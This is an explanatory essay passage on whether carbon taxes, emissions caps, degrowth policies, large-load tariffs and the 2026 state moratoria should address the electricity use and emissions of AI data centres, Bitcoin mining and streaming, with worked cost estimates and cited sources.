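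Pigou's own examples were special taxes on alcohol, petrol and cars. He also thought taxes could not produce a well-planned town, because some authority had to control what people built and where. Someone who wants a special charge on data centres, or a say in where they are built, can therefore cite Pigou too.

### What $100 a tonne would add

According to The Energy Mag, Cambridge's preliminary figures for Bitcoin in December 2025 were 190 TWh and 48 million tonnes a year. A carbon price of $100 a tonne would therefore add

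48 million tonnes ÷ 190 million MWh × $100 = about $25 per MWh.

The median price that miners reported to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance was $45 per MWh, so their electricity would cost 56% more.

The next table applies the same carbon price to AI and streaming. It uses the UN University's average of 422 grams per kWh for data centres and the world average of 458 grams for single uses.

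| Activity | Emissions | Added cost | What that amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining, 1 MWh | 253 kg | $25 | 46% of a miner's running costs |
| AI data centre, 1 MWh | 422 kg | $42 | 4% of the cost of building, equipping and powering it |
| Agent request with reasoning, 100 Wh | 46 g | 0.46 cents | $40 a year for 24 requests a day |
| Hour of streaming with screen, 77 Wh | 35 g | 0.35 cents | $3 a year for 833 hours |
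| Text prompt, 0.24 Wh | 0.11 g | 0.001 cents | 4 cents a year for ten prompts a day |

An AI data centre would pay more carbon tax per MWh than a Bitcoin mine, but the tax would barely affect its costs, because its chips and buildings cost about $1,000 for every MWh it uses. The carbon price would have to be about $1,300 a tonne to raise its costs by half.

Miners have no such cushion, and they cannot pass the tax on, since the market sets the price of bitcoin. At bitcoin's price on 27 November 2026, a year's mining subsidy covers typical running costs for up to 177 TWh. An extra $25 per MWh in tax would lower that limit to about 122 TWh. Actual electricity use would probably fall by less, because the tax depends on the source of the power. A miner using coal power, which emits roughly 1,000 grams of CO2 per kWh, would pay $100 per MWh, while one using hydropower would pay almost nothing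 and win more blocks as competitors shut down.

A carbon tax that charges the same for every tonne emitted could shut down a large part of one industry and barely affect the other two. Economists wouldn't call this unfair, because the activity that shrinks most is the one whose customers and investors pay the least per tonne emitted. But the tax wouldn't stop the growth of AI.

The tax could still cut AI's emissions substantially by changing how companies power it. Electricity from a gas plant that emits 400 grams per kWh would cost $40 more per MWh, which could easily lead a developer to choose wind with batteries over gas. AI companies would then use nearly as much electricity as before but cause fewer emissions.

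Even if the damage is higher than this, the industry could probably afford to pay for all of it. AI World reports that the economist Muller, in a 2026 working paper, put the damage from American data centres' emissions and air pollution at roughly $25 billion a year. If the data centres used 200 TWh (they used 176 TWh in 2023), that would be $125 per MWh, or about 11% of the cost of running an AI data centre and paying for its equipment. At present, the damage falls on people who breathe the air or live with a warmer climate.

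### Emissions caps

Governments can also limit emissions and let the market set the price. Under a cap-and-trade system, such as the European Union's, the government issues a fixed number of allowances. Power stations and factories must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, and can trade allowances with each other.

Suppose a country caps annual emissions at 100 million tonnes, and a new data centre uses 1 TWh a year from gas plants, which emit 400,000 tonnes to supply it. The plants have to buy 400,000 allowances from other companies. The price of allowances rises until it is cheaper for some companies, such as a steelworks or a coal plant, to emit less and sell theirs. Total emissions stay at 100 million tonnes, although the data centre has made electricity and steel more expensive.

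The same reasoning applies to Bitcoin mining and television. It also applies when people cut back. When someone in such a country gives up ChatGPT or watches fewer films, the power company needs fewer allowances, and another company can use the spare ones.

An emissions cap prevents a new data centre from raising total emissions only under conditions that often fail. The cap has to cover the power stations that supply the data centre, and it doesn't limit emissions from chip factories in countries without a cap. It also has to be tight, because if companies already hold more allowances than they need, the power stations can use the spare ones and emissions rise. The EU's system withholds allowances when too many go unused and later cancels some of them. Extra demand can reduce the number it cancels, so part of a new data centre's emissions may add to the total.

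The last condition is that the government does not loosen the emissions cap when prices rise. If it does, the new demand increases emissions. Governments are more likely to loosen the cap when the demand is large and unexpected, as AI's has been.

A clean electricity plan doesn't limit emissions the way a cap does, although politicians sometimes treat the two alike. *Should data centers pay a carbon tax?*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, describes a state that planned in 2019 to reach 100% clean electricity in 30 years. If the state builds every wind and solar farm in the plan but demand is higher than expected, it burns fossil fuels to fill the gap and misses the target, and nothing in the plan requires anyone else to emit less.

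### Weak prices and shared responsibility

The usual reply to the economists is that most of the world has no adequate carbon price. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 pricing policies cover just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions, at an average of nearly $21 a tonne. If that is the average for covered emissions, the average for all emissions is about $6. Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions* shows that less than a tenth of CO2 emissions face a price above $10. Many Western European countries charge $65 to $90, but they account for around 5% of the total.

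At a carbon price of $21 a tonne, a Bitcoin miner would pay about $5 per MWh and an AI data centre about $9. But most American miners and data centres pay no carbon price, so telling critics of AI to support carbon pricing instead means asking them to wait for a policy that may never arrive. HeraldNet's *AI ought to pay a price for its environmental damage*, an opinion piece, calls a global carbon tax the most efficient tool but places it deep in "political fantasyland". It describes pressure from local residents and investors as more promising, since this could push AI companies to use less energy and water.

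Slow Boring concludes instead that a carbon tax on data centres alone might pass, because voters dislike data centres as well as carbon taxes. Households would not see the tax on their bills, and the United States could penalise American companies that moved their computing to countries without a carbon price. The essay's moral argument is that people in hot countries such as Nigeria and Bangladesh will suffer most from the extra warming, while Americans are likely to receive most of the gains from AI.

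The essay makes this practical case for singling out AI, though it also calls much of the opposition to data centres overblown. But a tax on data centres alone would do nothing to encourage cheaper emissions cuts elsewhere. In the example above, the data centre would pay the tax and the cement works would carry on as before. The government would also have to work out which emissions each data centre causes, and the answer would depend on whether it used average or marginal figures.

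AI companies may also pay too little for electricity, even without counting the cost of carbon emissions. Litowitz and colleagues argue that a century of public investment and regulation has kept American industrial prices below the full social cost of generating power. They estimate that AI companies' electricity bill in 2028 could be about $23 billion, a small fraction of expected AI revenue. *AI Data Centers and Electricity Demand* (Thorbecke, 2026) finds that the stock market value of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft has risen more than $500 billion above its predicted level since ChatGPT appeared. It reports that the four companies nevertheless bargain hard for cheap power and pass costs on to other customers. If so, the companies share responsibility with the economic system, because they help keep electricity prices low for themselves.

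General targets also make it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. If a country's emissions came from 100 activities of equal size, the people behind each one could argue that they cause only 1% of the problem. If the government excused them all for that reason, emissions wouldn't fall. A carbon price avoids this because everyone pays without any argument about blame, but a national target with no price or rules behind it doesn't require anyone in particular to act.

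Rules for one product have sometimes worked very well. Governments removed lead from petrol country by country, without first agreeing a tax on all air pollution. The EU has limited the standby power of most household electronics, including televisions, to about half a watt since 2013. In both cases manufacturers had a cheap alternative that customers hardly noticed. Data centres might have similar alternatives in efficient cooling or batteries, but customers would notice a limit on how much AI they could use.

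### Blaming the power supply

Emissions from all three technologies depend heavily on the grid. By the Carbon Trust's figures, the same hour of streaming causes about 25 times as many emissions in Germany as in Sweden. No plausible change in viewing habits could make that much difference, which is good evidence that much of the blame belongs with the power supply.

Climate campaigners accuse AI companies of making the electricity supply dirtier. McKibben, in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers*, distinguishes between companies such as Google, which signed up for two large solar farms in Texas, and developers who install their own gas turbines. He fears that gas is becoming the default. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *One Affordability Battle After Another* cites Global Energy Monitor data showing that the number of American gas plants in development tripled in two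 years to meet demand from data centres. It also reports that Elon Musk's xAI ran 35 gas turbines in Memphis without an air permit.

Developers will not build all of the planned gas plants, for the same reasons they will not build all of the planned data centres. But the plans undermine the idea that AI companies use dirty power only because the grid supplies it, since a company that orders its own gas turbines is choosing its power supply.

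Free-market writers also blame the power supply, but they think governments have held it back. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) lists slow permits, too few transmission lines and badly designed market rules among the reasons suppliers could not add capacity quickly. When AI demand then exposed the shortage, officials blamed data centres because they were the most visible new users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the mismatch between supply and demand a fixable policy problem.

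ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers and What to Do About Them* offers a test of this view. Similar growth in data centres does not raise household bills by similar amounts everywhere, so data centres do not inherently push up bills. Some regions, such as PJM, pay generators in advance based on forecast demand, while others pay only for the electricity that generators deliver.

The comparison shows that market rules matter, but it doesn't rule out an effect from data centres. In a region with advance payments, bills rise because of both the rule and the forecast demand, and removing either would prevent the increase. *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight*, from the environmental group NRDC, makes a related objection to claims that data centres lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more sales. States with cheap electricity attract industries that use a lot of it, so low prices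 may cause high sales. It adds that data centres are so large and arrive so quickly that they can require expensive upgrades, unlike heat pumps or electric cars.

Clean power also takes time and materials to build, so it matters who uses it. Suppose a country can add 10 TWh of solar power a year and would use it to replace coal that emits 1,000 grams of CO2 per kWh, saving 10 million tonnes. If a new data centre takes 4 TWh of the solar power, the saving falls to 6 million tonnes. The data centre's owner can truthfully report that it runs on solar power, even though the country's emissions are 4 million tonnes higher than they would have been. The owner can avoid this only by paying for solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built.

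### An economy that depends on growth

Degrowth writers want rich countries to deliberately reduce production and energy use while protecting people's wellbeing. They doubt that cleaner power or better prices will be enough. They argue that companies compete for profit and shareholders expect it to rise, so a company that learns to make something with less energy uses the saving to sell more or to make a product that needs more energy. The rebound effect is, in their view, a normal result of how companies operate.

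The media scholar Laura Marks, who had defended the Shift Project's estimate for streaming, makes this argument about AI with two colleagues in *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (Marks, MacCormack and Li, 2026). They write that under shareholder capitalism "efficiency leads to doing more with more". They say that companies build infrastructure for needs they expect, then create those needs to justify it, and that the same happened with online video.

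They quote with approval a call to eliminate cryptocurrency, large language models, on-demand streaming platforms and immersive virtual worlds. This position is at least consistent, since it doesn't single out AI. They would keep only modest AI systems that serve purposes other than profit, and they planned an image generator small enough to train on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

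An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 24 years, so its energy use per dollar of output has to halve in that time to keep total energy use level. In 2025, for example, world electricity demand grew by 2.8% while emissions per kWh fell by about 2.8%, according to Ember, so total emissions from electricity barely changed.

However, energy use and emissions don't always rise in step with growth. The electricity used by data networks has risen much more slowly than internet traffic. Britain has roughly halved the emissions produced on its territory since 1990 while its economy has grown, partly by closing its coal plants. Degrowth writers answer that some of the industry moved abroad and that few countries are cutting emissions quickly enough. That is a reasonable objection to complacency, but in making it, they concede that emissions can fall in a growing economy.

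The cycle of expected and invented needs fits some of what AI companies do, such as adding AI to products whose users never asked for it. It fits less well with the 2026 shortage, when customers wanted more computing than Amazon could supply.

Economies without private ownership can also waste energy. The Soviet Union used more energy per unit of output than Western countries did, because its planners also wanted growth and its factories had little reason to save fuel. This is evidence against blaming capitalism alone, but not against blaming growth.

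Marks and colleagues also propose something close to Pigou's tax, in which governments would charge technology companies a price for electricity that reflects its environmental cost. They call this "effective, if unpopular". They expect companies to become more efficient and pass the remaining costs on to users, who would then use AI more carefully.

Degrowth writers have more reason than other economists to prefer caps to fixed taxes. A tax that adds 4% to the cost of an AI data centre would soon be outweighed by the much larger savings from more efficient chips and models. If companies really do turn every saving into more use, as degrowth theory holds, a fixed tax can't hold down the total for long. A cap can, because the price of allowances rises as demand grows.

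### Ethereum's saving and the market for miners' power

Ethereum cut its electricity use by more than 99.9% when it gave up proof of work, without a change in the economic system. Its coins still trade on open markets, and the people who secure the network still do so for profit.

Ethereum's switch to proof of stake was slow and voluntary. Hebous and Vernon (2023) note in *Cryptocarbon*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, that it took seven years, and they see no sign that Bitcoin's owners will follow. They estimate that the switch prevents 0.12% of world CO2 emissions a year, which is about 44 million tonnes by their own figures. That is too high if Ethereum used 21 TWh a year, because generating that much electricity entirely from coal would have emitted only about 21 million tonnes.

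Ethereum's users wanted a secure ledger and had no interest in the guesses that miners made to protect it, so removing the guesses saved a lot of energy without making the product worse. AI companies sell the results of computing, so when computing becomes cheaper, their customers have a reason to buy more.

The move from mining to AI supports the critics of growth, because a converted site keeps using electricity for a different purpose. Even Ethereum, which cut its electricity use by ending mining, is not an entirely clear counterexample, since CoreWeave, the cloud company that rents former Bitcoin sites for AI, began as an Ethereum miner.

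Few cryptocurrency mines have started converting to AI so far. The Energy Mag reports that only about 10% of the miners in Cambridge's latest survey had given any of their power to AI or similar computing. More than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it, and 10% definitely were not. The biggest obstacle was the cost of conversion. Nearly nine out of ten expected the practice to spread in the next several years.

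One activity's electricity use can fall sharply within the present economic system, but nothing in that system ensures that total use will fall too. World electricity demand grew by 849 TWh in 2025, about 40 times Ethereum's annual use before it switched to proof of stake. A cap on emissions would address this problem directly, and governments could adopt one without abandoning markets or growth.

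### Rules for one technology and rules for everyone

Governments have tried several kinds of rule, and few of them treat all users of electricity alike.

| Rule | What it covers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| China's ban, 2021 | Cryptocurrency mining | Miners moved abroad, and some stayed in secret |
| New York's moratorium, 2022 | New permits for fossil-fuelled power stations that supply proof-of-work mines directly | It ran for two years while mining grew elsewhere |
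| IMF proposal, 2024 | Electricity used for mining and in data centres, at different rates | Still a proposal |
| Large-load tariffs | Any customer above a certain size | Virginia's new charges start in January 2027 |
| New York's moratorium, 2026 | New large data centres | Construction paused, with new standards to come |

China's ban was the harshest of these rules and is the best evidence that mining moves elsewhere when a country restricts it. Bitcoin's total electricity use still rose the following year, according to Cambridge's revised estimates. Hebous and Vernon cite Cambridge figures that place 38% of mining in the United States, 21% still in China and 13% in Kazakhstan after the ban. The ban may have raised emissions for a time, because many Chinese miners had used hydropower in the rainy season and Kazakhstan gets most of its electricity from coal. It did free some of China's power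 for other uses, which was one of the government's aims.

New York's 2022 law was much narrower. It applied to power stations that burned fossil fuels to supply cryptocurrency mines, and a mine that bought electricity from the grid could still open. The law was partly about fuel, but it also singled out mining, because the same power station could have supplied an AI data centre without breaking it.

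Taxes are gentler than bans. Kazakhstan introduced one in 2022, charging miners 1 to 25 tenge per kWh (about 0.2 to 5.6 US cents). In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed a 30% tax on American miners' electricity, but Congress never passed it. Hebous and Vernon calculate that the climate damage would justify a tax of about 3 cents per kWh in the United States. A miner who pays 5 cents per kWh would have owed 1.5 cents under the 30% tax, so by that estimate the miners with the cheapest power would have paid too little.

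### The IMF's separate taxes on mining and data centres

In 2024 the IMF's *Carbon Emissions from AI and Crypto Are Surging* extended this approach to data centres. It recommends a carbon price coordinated across countries, with taxes on the AI and crypto industries until one exists.

| Industry | Tax for climate damage | Tax including air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | 4.7 cents per kWh | 8.9 cents per kWh |
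| Data centres | 3.2 cents per kWh | 5.2 cents per kWh |

The lower rate would double miners' electricity costs at the median price that Cambridge's miners reported. Hebous and Vernon estimate that their nearly identical rate of 4.5 cents per kWh would cut mining's emissions by about 45%. Under the revenue limit, adding $47 per MWh to typical running costs of $55.50 would cut the electricity miners could afford by 46%, from 177 TWh to 96 TWh. The lower rate would add only about 3% to an AI data centre's costs.

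Some of the IMF's other numbers should be used with care. It appears to link the 8.9-cent tax with revenue of $5.2 billion a year, but the working paper gives that figure for a 4.5-cent tax and $7 billion for the 8.9-cent tax. The IMF also says the tax on miners would cut emissions by 100 million tonnes a year. Cambridge estimates Bitcoin's total emissions at less than half that, so the IMF must be assuming far more mining, or much dirtier power, than there is now.

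A rule for one technology can also go out of date quickly, as the two rates show. The IMF set the lower rate for data centres because they tended to use greener electricity than miners. Hebous and Vernon's 4.5 cents for mining corresponds to a carbon price of $75 a tonne, which implies that mining emits 600 grams per kWh. Cambridge's preliminary figures imply 253 grams, which would justify a tax of only 1.9 cents at the same carbon price. The UN University's figure of 422 grams for data centres would justify 3.2 cents. If those figures are right, the IMF's reasoning now supports a higher rate for data centres than for mining.

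Cambridge's survey probably overstates how clean mining is, so the reversal isn't certain. But a carbon tax on power stations wouldn't depend on such an estimate, because each station would pay tax on the fuel it burned. It would also give miners a financial reason to switch from coal to hydropower. As Hebous and Vernon point out, a tax on electricity does this only if its rate varies by source.

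Any of these taxes could drive companies abroad, as China's ban did, which is why the IMF wants countries to coordinate. The Economists' Statement proposes a border adjustment, a charge on imports from countries with weaker carbon pricing. Customs officers can apply this charge to steel, but a chatbot's answers don't pass through customs, so a government would have to charge the company that sells the service, much as Slow Boring suggests.

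### Large-load tariffs and the 2026 moratoria

Large-load tariffs are closer to a general rule because they depend on how much power a customer wants. American Affairs, a policy journal, calls for prices that reflect how scarce grid capacity is, so that existing customers don't pay for new ones and flexible users can use spare capacity. It says the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, declared at the White House in March 2026, has the same aims.

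These tariffs address grid costs but not emissions. A data centre that pays for its own lines and gas turbines can comply fully and still emit millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The tariffs also barely affect streaming, since no household's television is a large load. This is reasonable because televisions don't require a new substation.

The moratoria of 2026 target data centre buildings. By June, 14 American states had considered one, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*. The Star's *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) describes a New Hampshire bill to ban all new data centres for a year and a Michigan resolution that asked only for a pause in state incentives. Maine's bill, which the governor vetoed, covered data centres of more than 20 MW.

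New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reports that the order pauses permits for new large data centres for up to a year while regulators write standards for energy, water and other effects. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted development at $10 billion. The longer-term effect will depend on the standards and on whether developers build in other states instead. New York had not attracted the biggest data centres before the order, so developers may not have to change their plans much.

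Hochul's stated reasons were mostly local. *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (King, 2026) quotes her as saying that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" or with noise and water problems. A pause is a sensible response if the state uses the time to decide who pays for new power lines and how much water a site may take. It is a crude climate policy, because it stops a data centre that would run on wind power as well as one that would burn gas.

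Earlier the same year, Hochul had softened New York's goals for cutting greenhouse gases, citing the cost of energy to consumers. This is a strong example for people who want criticism to be aimed at the economic system, because the state became stricter with one kind of building, of which it had few large ones, while becoming more lenient about everyone else's emissions.
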